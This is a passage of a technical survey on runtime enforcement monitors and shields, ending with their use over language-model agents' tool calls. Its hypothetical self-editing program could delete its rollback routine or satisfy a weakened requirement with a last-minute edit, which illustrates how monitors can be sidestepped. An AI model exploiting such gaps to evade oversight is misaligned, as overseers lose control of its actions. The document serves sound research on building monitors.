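Mallios and colleagues find that a given monitor may enforce a policy on one program without enforcing it on all programs. But they also prove that if *some* monitor enforces a policy on one program, then some monitor enforces it on all programs, so target-specific monitors as a class can enforce no more policies than general ones. The second monitor contains the first one and the program it was made for. It runs these two and ignores the program it is supposed to be monitoring. They compare this to a company that has a patch for one version of an application. Instead of writing patches for the other versions, the company installs the patched version on every computer and ignores what the old ones do.

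This trick works because the definition behind the theorem requires soundness but not transparency. The trick resembles the monitor that ignores its target and always produces the same valid sequence. Mallios and colleagues show that the equivalence can fail if the monitor isn't allowed to disconnect the program in this way. They doubt that any single restriction would make the two notions differ for every policy and program.

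Their model also makes explicit an assumption behind edit automata, that the monitor will get to perform the actions it has planned. In their basic model, a system may stop at any point, for instance because of a power cut. Suppose that the monitor for requirement 2 has withheld `edit, fail, edit, pass` and is now releasing these actions one by one. If the power fails after the first, the output is a single unanswered edit. When a system can stop at any point, no monitor can precisely enforce a property that isn't prefix closed, where precise enforcement means allowing exactly the valid executions. The set of enforceable properties then shrinks from the renewal properties to the safety properties. The stronger results for edit automata return if one assumes fairness, which means that every component, including the monitor, keeps getting its turn.

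Knowledge of the program can also make up for a monitor's limited view. Mallios and colleagues compare monitors that check all of a program's inputs and outputs with monitors that check only its inputs. The first kind can generally enforce more. Suppose nobody may delete a secret file on a Unix system, and guests may not see its contents. A monitor that checks only the commands going into the kernel, the core of the operating system, can block a command to delete the file. It cannot guarantee the second rule, because it has no information about whether the kernel correctly recognizes guests.

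But if we know that this particular kernel handles guests correctly and displays no secret files while it starts up, checking the inputs is enough to enforce both rules. The monitor then has less to do while the system runs, and its code, which the owners have to trust, can be smaller. However, the owners also have to trust that their beliefs about the kernel are correct.

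## Requirements that concern many executions at once

A monitor usually watches only one execution, however much information it has about the program. Whether the program meets the ban on information flow or requirement 5 (the success rate) also depends on its other executions. A monitor can still enforce some requirements of this kind, either by producing the other executions itself or, if the owners agree, by restricting what each execution can do.

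### Two executions that leak a secret

A ban on information flow is not a property, because no test of single executions can express it. Suppose a program holds a secret bit x and publishes a bit y, so that each execution is a pair (x, y). Program A can produce (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so both values of x remain possible whatever y is. Program B can produce only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so anyone who sees y knows x. Program A complies with the ban, so a test for compliance would have to accept all four of its executions. Both executions of B are among those four, so B would pass too, although it always reveals its secret. Schneider argues this way, citing a proof that McLean published in 1994.

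A monitor that sees (1, 1) therefore cannot distinguish A from B. It can even cause the leak by halting A whenever y is about to differ from x. Any bit A then publishes equals x, as it would in B, and so reveals the secret. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker may also learn something just from seeing that a program has stopped.

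### Hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. It represents a program as the set T of its executions, and a hyperproperty H as the collection of all acceptable sets of executions. T satisfies H if and only if T ∈ H. Every policy is a hyperproperty under this definition, but the term is mainly useful for policies that are not properties.

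The definitions of safety and liveness carry over. For a safety property, the bad thing is a finite execution. For a safety hyperproperty, it is a finite set M of finite executions, which an observer could collect by repeatedly restarting the program. Write M ≤ T if every execution in M is a prefix of some execution in T. Then S is a safety hyperproperty if and only if, for every T,

T ∉ S ⇒ ∃ M : M ≤ T ∧ (∀ T′ : M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ S),

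and L is a liveness hyperproperty if and only if

∀ M : ∃ T′ : M ≤ T′ ∧ T′ ∈ L.

An observer can thus detect any violation of S from finitely many observations, and no further executions can repair it. Whatever the observer has seen, further executions could still make the program satisfy L. Every hyperproperty is the conjunction of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, just as every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

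The ban on information flow can be a liveness or a safety hyperproperty, depending on how it is stated. The version that A satisfies and B violates requires every public output to be possible with every secret. This is a liveness hyperproperty, because adding (0, 1) and (1, 0) would make B acceptable. A stricter version, observational determinism, requires the public outputs to be the same whenever the public inputs are. This is a safety hyperproperty, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) together violate it no matter what executions are added. Program A also violates it because its output varies, even though the variation reveals nothing about x.

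Two executions are always enough to show that a program violates observational determinism. Clarkson and Schneider call a safety hyperproperty k-safety if k executions are always enough to show a violation. Another example is a rule for programs that split a secret into k shares: the program must not output all k shares, even across different executions. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a program satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, running side by side, satisfy a corresponding safety property.

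They also apply the theory to averages. A service provider's promise that the mean response time in each execution will be at most one second is a property. A promise about the mean over *all* executions is not a property, because it allows slow executions as long as they are rare. It is a liveness hyperproperty, since an additional execution with many quick responses can always bring the mean down. Limiting every response time to one second would guarantee the same mean and be a safety property, but it would also forbid the rare slow executions.

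### Success rates, expected reward and equal treatment

Requirement 5 has the same form as the promise about the overall mean. So do requirements on expected reward, where each execution σ earns a reward r(σ), and on equal treatment of groups (fairness in the statistical sense, not in scheduling). If Pr stands for probability, they can be written as

- Pr(`done`) ≥ 0.9,
- Σ Pr(σ) · r(σ) ≥ c, and
- |Pr(accept | group a) − Pr(accept | group b)| ≤ κ.

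The success rate is a special case of expected reward, in which an execution earns 1 if it contains `done` and 0 otherwise.

Like requirement 5, the other two are not properties. An acceptable program may sometimes earn a low reward, and it may accept one applicant from group a and reject one from group b. But it must not earn the low reward every time, or accept everyone from group a and nobody from group b.

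A set of executions does not record how often each one occurs, so these formulas need more information. Clarkson and Schneider supply it by encoding the probability of each step in the program's states. This is enough for a definition, but a real monitor observes actions and has to estimate their probabilities.

### Eight successes in ten runs

Suppose our program has done its task in 8 of 10 runs. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is 90%, the probability of 8 or fewer successes is

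1 − 10 · 0.9⁹ · 0.1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.387 − 0.349 ≈ 0.26.

A program that meets requirement 5 exactly would do this badly about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that the program violates the requirement. It doesn't show that the program meets it either, because a program with a true success rate of 70% has a 38% chance of at least 8 successes. Even 10 successes out of 10 would not be conclusive, since a program with a true success rate of 80% would do that 11% of the time.

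A monitor can therefore only report evidence, and it can make two kinds of error. It may raise an alarm about a program that meets the requirement, or stay silent about one that does not. More runs reduce both:

| Runs | When the monitor raises an alarm | False alarms at a true rate of 90% | Missed violations at a true rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 or fewer successes | 7% | 68% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer successes | 4% | 13% |

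No finite number of runs brings both errors to zero, and a true success rate of 89% would be much harder to detect than one of 80%. The calculation also assumes that this rate stays constant, which may not hold if the program edits itself between runs.

### Running a second copy without the secret

Information flow is easier to handle in one respect, because a monitor can prevent it without estimating probabilities. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposed running a program once for each security level. With two levels, the program runs as a public copy and a secret copy. The monitor gives the public copy default values instead of secret inputs and releases only its public outputs. It gives the secret copy all inputs but releases only its secret outputs. Public outputs then cannot depend on secrets, because the copy that produces them receives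 no secret inputs.

One example is a script on a webmail page that reads an e-mail and puts its text into the web address of an image. When the browser requests the image, it sends the text to an outside server. Under secure multi-execution, the public copy receives `undefined` instead of the text, so its request reveals nothing about the e-mail. The secret copy reads the real e-mail, but the monitor blocks its request. If the script asks the user a question whose answer is public, the public copy asks it and the secret copy reuses the answer, so the user answers only once.

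Devriese and Piessens proved two results for a simple deterministic programming language:

- The method is sound for every program if the public copy always runs first. An observer of the public outputs cannot infer a secret even from their timing or from whether the program finishes.
- The method is transparent for programs that already keep their secrets, including in whether they finish. Whenever such a program terminates normally, it receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs on each channel as it would without the monitor.

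This does not contradict Schneider's theorem, which concerns monitors that watch a single execution. The method also does not need to detect leaks. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), no technique can detect them exactly, either before or during a run. TightLip, an earlier system for Linux, also ran a second copy without confidential data, but it compared the two copies to find leaks, and the comparison became meaningless once their behavior differed. Secure multi-execution needs no comparison because it assigns each output to one of the copies in advance. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* reports that all known transparent methods against information flow rely on multiple executions.

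Transparency is not guaranteed for programs that run forever. A program that sends one secret output and then loops endlessly leaks nothing, but its public copy never finishes, so the secret copy never runs and the output is lost. The effect on leaky programs varies. The webmail script still loads its image, but a secret copy that needs a public input will wait forever if the public copy never reads it.

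The extra copies also take more time or memory. Devriese and Piessens tested the method with two levels on seven standard JavaScript benchmarks and one of their own. Running the copies one after the other usually at least doubled the running time. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added 2% to 25% to the running time in most cases, but increased memory use by 50% to 100%. Their own benchmark, which spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs, ran faster in parallel than the original because the two copies could wait at the same time.

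Barthe, Crespo and colleagues (2012), in *Secure multi-execution through static program transformation*, achieved the same effect by rewriting the program before it runs. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, extended the method to programs that are allowed to release certain secrets.

Extra copies offer no comparable guarantee for requirement 5. If a program never does its task, all of its copies fail.

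### Monitoring a known number of executions

Secure multi-execution prevents one kind of violation. Coenen and colleagues investigated enforcement for a wider range of hyperproperties, written in HyperLTL. This logic, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, adds quantifiers over executions to linear temporal logic. Observational determinism, for example, becomes

∀π ∀π′ : (o(π) ↔ o(π′)) W (i(π) ↮ i(π′)).

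It means that in any two executions π and π′, the public outputs o agree until the public inputs i differ, or forever if the inputs never differ.

If a fixed number n of executions run in parallel, a monitor can treat them as one large execution and translate the formula into ordinary temporal logic. Before the program starts, an algorithm solves a game in which the monitor chooses the outputs and the environment chooses the inputs. The monitor lets the program's outputs through as long as it would still have a winning strategy afterwards. Otherwise, it takes over and chooses the outputs itself. Coenen and colleagues restrict this method to formulas that, like the one above, apply to all combinations of executions.

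The worst-case time to solve the game grows triply exponentially with n. Coenen and colleagues tested a protocol that gives two processes access to a shared resource, and required it to treat them symmetrically. For two executions, solving the game took 313 seconds, after which the monitor processed 10,000 steps in less than 0.2 seconds. For more than two, their tool did not finish constructing the game within two hours.

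The problem is harder if executions come one after another without limit, as when a fitness tracker uploads a new stream of data every day. In this setting, no algorithm can decide for every such formula whether a monitor can enforce it. Coenen and colleagues therefore also describe a monitor that only ensures that the current session is compatible with the earlier ones, although the next session may then have no acceptable outcome. A monitor also cannot, in general, enforce the requirement that *some* execution has a certain feature, because that execution might always come in a later session.

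### Fairness shields

A requirement on a rate is easier to enforce if it covers a fixed number of decisions within one run. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applies this to classifiers that recommend accepting or rejecting people, for example for a job or a loan. Applicants from two groups, a and b, arrive one at a time. For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for overruling it, then makes the final decision.

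After T applicants, the shield must have kept the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates within a limit κ:

|n_a1/n_a − n_b1/n_b| ≤ κ.

Here n_a is the number of applicants from group a, n_a1 is the number of those accepted, and n_b and n_b1 are the same counts for group b. If one group has no applicants, the difference counts as zero. This measure is called demographic parity. A second measure, equal opportunity, compares only applicants who were suitable, so it can be used only if their suitability becomes known after the decision.

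The limit must hold in every run, not just on average. A shield can always meet it by rejecting everyone, since both acceptance rates are then zero. To avoid such needless interventions, Cano and colleagues look for the shield with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the limit.

They compute it backwards from the end of the run. Let v(τ) be the lowest expected cost after a history τ of applicants and decisions. After T applicants, v(τ) is 0 if the difference is within the limit and infinite if it is not. For shorter histories,

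v(τ) = Σₓ θ(x) · min{v(τ, follow), v(τ, overrule) + c},

where x is the next applicant's group, recommendation and cost c, and θ(x) is the probability of that combination. The infinite cost makes the shield intervene early enough. If it had accepted 50 applicants from group a and rejected 49 from group b, no decision on the hundredth applicant could bring the difference down to 10 percentage points.

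The number of histories grows exponentially with T, but demographic parity depends only on the four counts. The algorithm therefore needs only one value for each combination of counts, and its time and memory grow polynomially with T. The owners have to supply or estimate θ. A wrong estimate can make the interventions more burdensome than necessary, but the limit still holds.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four datasets about income, criminal justice, credit and bank marketing, with limits between 5 and 20 percentage points. The classifiers never exceeded the limit with a shield, but without one they exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. Computing a shield for demographic parity over 100 applicants took about one second and 30 MB of memory. For equal opportunity over 75 applicants, it took 1.5 seconds and 1.3 GB.

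The effect on accuracy varied much more. With a limit of 10 percentage points, average accuracy fell by less than 9% in every test of demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the loss ranged from under 2% to about 60%, and it exceeded 50% on the credit data.

A shield can enforce the limit in every period and still exceed it over all the periods together. In an example adapted from Cano and colleagues, one applicant from group a and nine from group b apply in the first period, and the shield rejects them all. In the second period, nine from a and one from b apply, and it accepts them all. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal within each period, but overall the shield has accepted nine out of ten applicants from a and one out of ten from b.

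Reusing the same shield in every period guarantees the overall limit only if both groups have equally many applicants in each period. Cano and colleagues also built a shield that is recomputed at the start of each period to account for earlier decisions. It stayed within the limit in all their ten-period simulations. However, its formal guarantee requires enough applicants from both groups, and for equal opportunity that condition held in only about half of the runs.

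### Observed frequencies and underlying probabilities

A fairness shield limits the frequencies observed in a run, whereas the earlier formula for equal treatment concerns the underlying probabilities. A classifier that accepts every applicant with a probability of 50% treats both groups alike. Yet with 50 applicants from each group, the acceptance rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points in about 27% of runs, and a shield with a 10-point limit would intervene in those runs. Some of the violations that Cano and colleagues observed without a shield may therefore be due to chance. A shielded run that stays within the limit also does not show that the classifier is unbiased, since the shield may have corrected its bias.

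The same distinction applies to requirement 5. If the program works through an endless queue of tasks, no finite number of failures determines its long-run success rate. But if the owners require it to complete at least 90 of the first 100 tasks, the eleventh failure among those tasks violates the requirement. This version of the requirement is a safety property of a single execution, and a monitor can determine with certainty whether the program has met it.

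A fairness shield can enforce its requirement by replacing a rejection with an acceptance, because the requirement applies only to the decisions. A monitor that cannot do the tasks itself cannot enforce a requirement about task success this way, because it cannot replace a failed task with a successful one.

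## Enforcing eventual success with deadlines or a model of the system

A monitor's owners can help it enforce eventual success by setting a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. They can also supply a model of the system, from which an algorithm computes which actions lead to success or at least keep it possible.

### From "eventually" to "within k steps"

If requirement 2 (an answer to every edit) has a deadline of k actions, one of the k actions after each `edit` must be a `pass` or a `rollback`. If k is 3, the sequence `edit, fail, fail, fail` violates the requirement, whatever actions follow.

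Deadlines in seconds are harder to classify. Suppose a `rollback` must follow within three seconds, and take an execution in which the clock stops after two seconds while the program keeps performing other actions forever. The `rollback` never comes, so the execution violates the rule. But each of its prefixes could still continue with a timely `rollback`, so by the usual definition the rule is not a safety property. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) handles such cases by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, for instance that time always moves on. Under that condition, every violation can be detected once the three seconds are over. The set U in Basin and colleagues' theorem on observable actions, which contains the executions that can occur, serves the same purpose.

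The owners have to choose a specific k. *Finitary Fairness* studies a compromise in which some bound must exist but nobody has to specify it. For requirement 2, this excludes only executions in which the waits for an answer grow without limit, say from one step to two, then three, and so on. The compromise simplifies proofs that programs terminate, but it doesn't help a monitor. Whenever an edit gets its answer, the execution so far has a largest wait, so it is valid. An execution with ever-growing waits therefore has infinitely many valid prefixes but is itself invalid, which means that requirement 2 with an unspecified bound is not a renewal property. Edit automata can't enforce it, although they can enforce requirement 2 with a fixed bound or with no bound.

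At the deadline, a monitor that can cause actions performs the `rollback` itself. If k is 3 and the program attempts `edit, fail, fail, deploy`, the monitor inserts a `rollback` before the `deploy`. This insertion changes no valid execution. If the program instead starts a test at that point, the monitor has to roll back the edit without waiting for the result, because a `fail` would already be a violation, even though the edit might have passed.

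A monitor that can only halt the program can enforce the same rule, but the unanswered edit stays in place. The edit also stays if the program stops by itself before using up its k steps. A deadline in seconds solves this problem if the monitor has a clock and can perform the `rollback`.

For requirement 3 (completion of the task), the monitor has no action equivalent to the `rollback`. If the program is about to take its last permitted step without completing the task, the monitor can only stop the run. The output formally satisfies the new requirement because it is too short to miss the deadline, just as halting enforces a maximum wait counted in steps. The owners get an unfinished task, but they learn when to stop waiting and can try something else.

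### Choosing the limit

A limit also stops runs that would have succeeded. Suppose that each step completes the task with probability p, whatever happened before. Every run then succeeds eventually with probability 1, and the share that a limit of k steps cuts off is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

| Limit | Runs cut off if p = 0.1 | Runs cut off if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 35% | 60% |
| 20 steps | 12% | 36% |
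| 50 steps | 0.5% | 8% |
| 100 steps | 0.003% | 0.6% |

At p = 0.1, a limit of 20 steps lowers the success rate from 100% to 88%, so the monitor itself causes a violation of requirement 5, which covers the success rate. The limit must be at least 22 steps to meet that requirement. But if the owners overestimated p and it is really 0.05, a limit of 22 steps cuts off 32% of runs.

Under these assumptions, halting doesn't even save time, because a run that has lasted 20 steps has the same prospects as a new one. A limit is worth having if some runs get stuck. Suppose half of all runs can never finish and the other half finish with probability 0.1 at each step. A run that is still unfinished after 20 steps has an 89% chance of being stuck, and after 50 steps the chance is 99.5%. The owners have to weigh the steps wasted on stuck runs against the successes they would lose by halting runs that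 could still finish.

A deterministic program with n possible states and no inputs either finishes within n steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. A limit of n steps therefore never stops a run that would have finished. But a program with one kilobyte of memory can have 2⁸¹⁹² states, so a usable limit of this kind requires a much coarser description of the system.

### Supervisory control

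Control engineers have worked with such descriptions since the 1980s. In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor monitors a system's events and allows or blocks commands in response. Renard, Falcone and colleagues compare this with runtime enforcement in *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*. An enforcement monitor usually works from the property alone, whereas engineers build a supervisor from a model of the system by removing the forbidden states and the uncontrollable transitions that lead to them.

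Suppose our program can delete its own rollback routine, and its tests run on an outside service that may close at any time. The owners want to avoid the state in which the program can neither test nor roll back. The monitor cannot keep the service open, so once the rollback routine is gone, a single uncontrollable event can lead to the forbidden state. The supervisor therefore also has to exclude the state in which only the rollback routine is missing, so it blocks the deletion. A monitor without the model would allow the deletion while the tests still work.

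If the cutting also removes the initial state, no supervisor can guarantee the requirement. Renard and colleagues find the same limit for enforcement monitors, which must account for every possible sequence of uncontrollable events.

Ramadge and Wonham also wanted supervisors to be nonblocking, meaning that the system can always reach a marked state, such as the completion of a task. Here the supervisor also removes states from which no path leads to `done`. It still doesn't make the system take such a path. A program that edits itself and fails tests forever may be able to reach `done` from every state it passes through.

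### Enforcement as a game

To guarantee success, the monitor needs a strategy that works whatever happens. Computer scientists model this as a game between the system, which includes the monitor, and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses an input x, the system chooses an output y, and the game moves from state g to state δ(g, x, y). A strategy is winning if the system wins by following it against every sequence of inputs, and the winning region is the set of states from which such a strategy exists.

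In a safety game, the system has to stay within a set F of safe states. An algorithm finds the winning region W by starting with F and repeatedly removing the states from which the environment can force the system out:

W₀ = F, Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : ∀ x ∃ y : δ(g, x, y) ∈ Wᵢ}.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car moves as many cells per step as its speed and can reduce its speed by one before each move. At speed 3, it moves two cells, then one, then stops, so it needs three cells. If only two are left, it can't avoid going over the edge, even though it is still on solid ground.

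If the system has to reach a goal instead, the algorithm starts with the set G of goal states and adds states from which the system can force its way in:

A₀ = G, Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {g : ∀ x ∃ y : δ(g, x, y) ∈ Aᵢ}.

From a state in Aᵢ, the system can reach the goal within i steps, whatever the environment does. In a game with n states, the set stops growing after at most n rounds. So if the system can guarantee reaching the goal eventually, it can guarantee reaching it within n steps, and the owners can take the deadline from the model instead of guessing it.

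This relies on a strategy that is certain to succeed. If each attempt at the task succeeds with probability 0.1, a program that keeps trying reaches the goal with probability 1, but no finite number of steps guarantees success.

### Shields

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) used safety games to protect hardware. Engineers often cannot verify every critical property of a complex circuit design. Instead, an algorithm can use those properties to compute a shield, a small additional circuit that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects wrong outputs. The algorithm doesn't need to analyze the design, so the same shield works for any design with the same inputs and outputs.

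The circuit must produce an output at every clock step, so the shield cannot halt it, insert steps or hold outputs back as an edit automaton would. The shield must immediately choose a replacement that keeps the game in the winning region.

One of their examples is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Let p = 1 if such a vehicle is approaching, and let h = 1 or f = 1 if the design gives the highway or the farm road a green light. A shield for these two rules needs no memory:

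h′ = ¬p ∧ h, f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f.

If the design turns both lights green, the shield keeps the highway green and turns the farm road red.

A third rule requires both lights to be red before green passes from one road to the other, so the shield must store the previous lights. Suppose the farm road has green and the design then outputs green for both roads. The shield can turn either the highway light or both lights red. A correct design could have chosen either option, so the shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. It may deviate from the design for at most k steps in a row after a violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits how much it changes the design's output.

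Lights that stay red forever would satisfy the rules, as in Ammann's example. Bloem and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring the shield to change outputs only when necessary and as little as possible. Any progress the traffic makes comes from the design.

### Shields for learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, where each action in a state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Both kinds of shield work during training and in use.

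The designers need a safety property and a simplified model of the environment to compute the shield. The model may leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, so it can be finite even if the environment is not. But it must allow everything the environment can do, since the guarantee doesn't cover events that the model excludes.

The agent is still responsible for completing the task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent has to cross slippery ground to a goal without falling into lava. The property that the shield enforces covers only the lava, so the agent has to learn the way to the goal itself. Keeping the agent out of danger may make this learning easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal.

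### Keeping the goal within reach

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, include liveness properties in the game. They use a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), whose formulas have the form

(A ∧ □◇a₁ ∧ □◇a₂ ∧ …) → (B ∧ □◇b₁ ∧ □◇b₂ ∧ …).

If the environment obeys the rules A and makes each aᵢ true again and again, the system must obey the rules B and make each bⱼ true again and again.

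Their example is a pump in a mine. It has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode, and the model assumes that the two never occur together. Georgescu and colleagues add the goal that high water always eventually clears. No controller can guarantee this, because methane could stay in the mine forever and keep the pump off. The goal can be achieved only if we also assume that, again and again, the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row.

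The shield blocks any action that would leave the winning region. The goal therefore remains achievable from every state the agent visits, as long as the assumptions hold, but Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield does not enforce the goal. Such a shield could stop our program from deleting its rollback routine, but the program could still edit itself and fail tests forever without using the routine.

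The assumptions may also turn out to be false, for example if high water and methane occur together. Georgescu and colleagues' system then pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. It also weakens the guarantees if they are no longer achievable. Finally, it computes a new shield. In the mine, the new rule requires the pump to run at high water only if there is no methane.

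They trained agents for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds and then tested them in a mine that broke the original assumption:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a fixed shield for both original rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules, no learning | 100% | 100% | −1018 |

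The adaptive shield complies with the rules and earns a reward close to that of the fixed shield. However, "success" here means meeting the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. The repair also weakens the rules in the second test, the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to reach divers at various depths without running out of oxygen. When oxygen runs out faster than assumed in the model, the repair keeps the oxygen rule and relaxes the requirement to reach depths that are no longer reachable.

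### Pushing the agent towards the goal

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, describe a shield that does enforce liveness. It can handle any property of infinite executions that a finite automaton can recognize, including everything that linear temporal logic can express. Before the agent starts, an algorithm solves the game and summarizes many winning strategies in a template, which marks certain actions in certain states:

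- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a co-live action only finitely often.
- If it is infinitely often in a state that offers an action from a live group, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

The last rule is strong fairness, applied to the agent's own choices.

The agent has a policy that gives each available action a a probability μ(a). The shield changes these probabilities according to what has happened so far:

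- For an unsafe action, μ″(a) = 0.
- For a co-live action, μ″(a) = μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has taken it).
- For an action from a live group, μ″(a) = μ(a) + γ · (number of times the agent has passed up the group since last using it).

Other actions keep their probabilities. The shield then sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, removes actions whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The parameter γ sets how strongly the shield changes the probabilities, and the agent's owners can adjust it while the agent runs. A robot's owners might raise it when the battery is low and the robot has to reach its charging station.

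Suppose that after a failed test our program chooses `edit` with a probability of 99% and `rollback` with 1%, and that `rollback` forms a live group. Let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After n edits in a row without a `rollback`, the probability of `rollback` before the threshold applies is

(0.01 + 0.1n) / (1 + 0.1n).

After ten edits, it is about 50%. After 188, `edit` falls below the threshold and the shield forces a `rollback`. The method therefore has a deadline, measured in opportunities instead of steps. A smaller γ reduces interference but makes the deadline later.

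Co-live actions make it possible to enforce persistence properties, which no edit automaton can enforce under the strict standard. Requirement 4 (an end to failed tests) is an example. If the original code passes every test but an edited version may fail, the template can mark the testing of edited code as co-live. With γ = 0.1, the shield permits at most ten such tests in each state of the model and then blocks them, so the failures end. But it blocks the eleventh test even if that test and all later ones would have passed. If requirement 1 (no untested deployment) also applies, the program eventually can't deploy any more edits. Anand and colleagues can enforce more than Ligatti and colleagues because their shield doesn't have to leave every valid execution unchanged.

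They prove closeness rather than strict transparency. For any fixed length and any margin, the owners can choose γ and θ small enough that the probability of each acceptable history of that length falls by no more than the margin. Under further conditions, the agent's expected reward also stays within any chosen margin of its original value.

For this guarantee, the algorithm needs the graph of states and possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. The agent must start in the winning region, and its policy must give every available action a nonzero probability, which the designers can arrange by perturbing the policy slightly. Every run meets the goal if the template treats chance events as an opponent's moves, while runs meet it with probability 1 if the template treats those events as random.

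If the agent can get from any state to any other, a policy that sometimes tries every action will visit the goal infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. Anand and colleagues point out that these visits are very rare. The shield makes them more frequent here, which the liveness property doesn't require.

They tested this on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. The rewards were far from a target area in 189 grids and close to it in 194. In each grid, they trained a robot to maximize its average reward, then required it to keep returning to the target area and counted its visits over 100,000 steps. For a similar average reward, the shield produced many more visits than a simple method that makes the robot's choices more random. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, more steeply when the target was far from the rewards.

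Anand and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of numbers. They did not compare their shield with the most similar existing ones, because those tools were not accessible. They also used the shield to direct a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad, since the lander's policy landed it safely but not necessarily on the pad. For this test they provide recordings but no success rate.

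### Does the monitor have to be able to reach the goal itself?

The lander's shield can steer towards the pad because it can choose among the lander's controls. This suggests that a monitor can guarantee a goal only if it could reach the goal by itself.

A monitor that guarantees the goal for every program must contain a winning strategy. The guarantee has to hold even for a program that does nothing or always makes the least helpful choice, and with such a program the system can reach the goal only through the monitor's interventions.

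The monitor's strategy for reaching the goal can be slow, as long as it is reliable. The monitor can let a better program act while the strategy could still reach the goal in time, and take over only when the program's next action or further delay would make that impossible. In the older simplex architecture, a dependable controller similarly supervises an unreliable one.

But the monitor must be able to complete the task in reality, not only in the model. Outputting `done` may win the game for requirement 3, but, as with edit automata, it doesn't complete the task. The model would have to include the actions that make up the task, and the algorithm would have to find a way to complete it using them.

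The claim fails if the monitor can rely on the program to take helpful steps often enough. Suppose the monitor only blocks actions that would put the goal out of reach, the goal is never more than ten steps away, and the program takes each helpful step with a probability of at least one half. The program then has a probability of at least 1/1024 of reaching the goal within any ten steps. Over an endless run, it reaches the goal with probability 1, although the monitor never chooses an action. The average wait can be as long as 2,046 steps if every unhelpful step puts the program back to ten steps from the goal.

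A program may never reach its goal even if each helpful action always keeps some positive probability. If the program needs a single action and its probability is 1/2 at the first opportunity, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, there is a 29% chance that the program never takes it. Learning can shrink probabilities in this way, so an assumption that held for the original policy may stop holding later.

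An assumption about the environment can make success possible without ensuring it. In the mine, methane-free periods make it possible to clear the water, but the pump still has to run. If the controller under the shield might not run it, the monitor must be able to switch it on.

Owners can also divide the work between enforcement and proof. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) shows how to construct monitors that enforce a class of safety properties only by suppressing actions. If such a monitor cannot enforce a property, the paper suggests splitting the property into smaller ones and enforcing those that the monitor can. The owners then have to establish the rest another way, for example by proving that the program finishes its task if it never performs certain actions.

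## Runtime enforcement for language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a database query, a refund or a shell command. The model writes each call as text, with the tool's name and arguments. A separate program runs the call and adds its output to the text that the model reads before writing the next call. In the theory, the model is the target and the tool calls are its actions. A monitor between the model and the tools can stop any call before it takes effect.

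The monitor usually has to decide on each call immediately, because the model needs that call's output to choose the next one. The owners write their policy in a temporal language, and a solver or an automaton checks whether the policy allows each call before it runs.

### Runs that end

An agent's run normally ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call. Developers therefore use temporal logic over finite runs, where □p means that p holds at every step up to the last, and ◇p means that p holds at some step before the run ends. If a requirement is "currently false" when the run ends, that verdict becomes final.

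Finite runs change the hierarchy of properties. Requirement 4 (an end to failed tests) has the form ◇□p. In a finite run it holds exactly when the last action is not a failed test, because the point from which no test fails may be the last step. "Tests pass again and again", of the form □◇p, likewise means only that the last action is a passed test. This removes the difference between persistence and response properties, which determined what an edit automaton can enforce. It also makes requirement 4 much weaker, since a program that has failed a hundred tests can satisfy it with a single `edit` before it stops.

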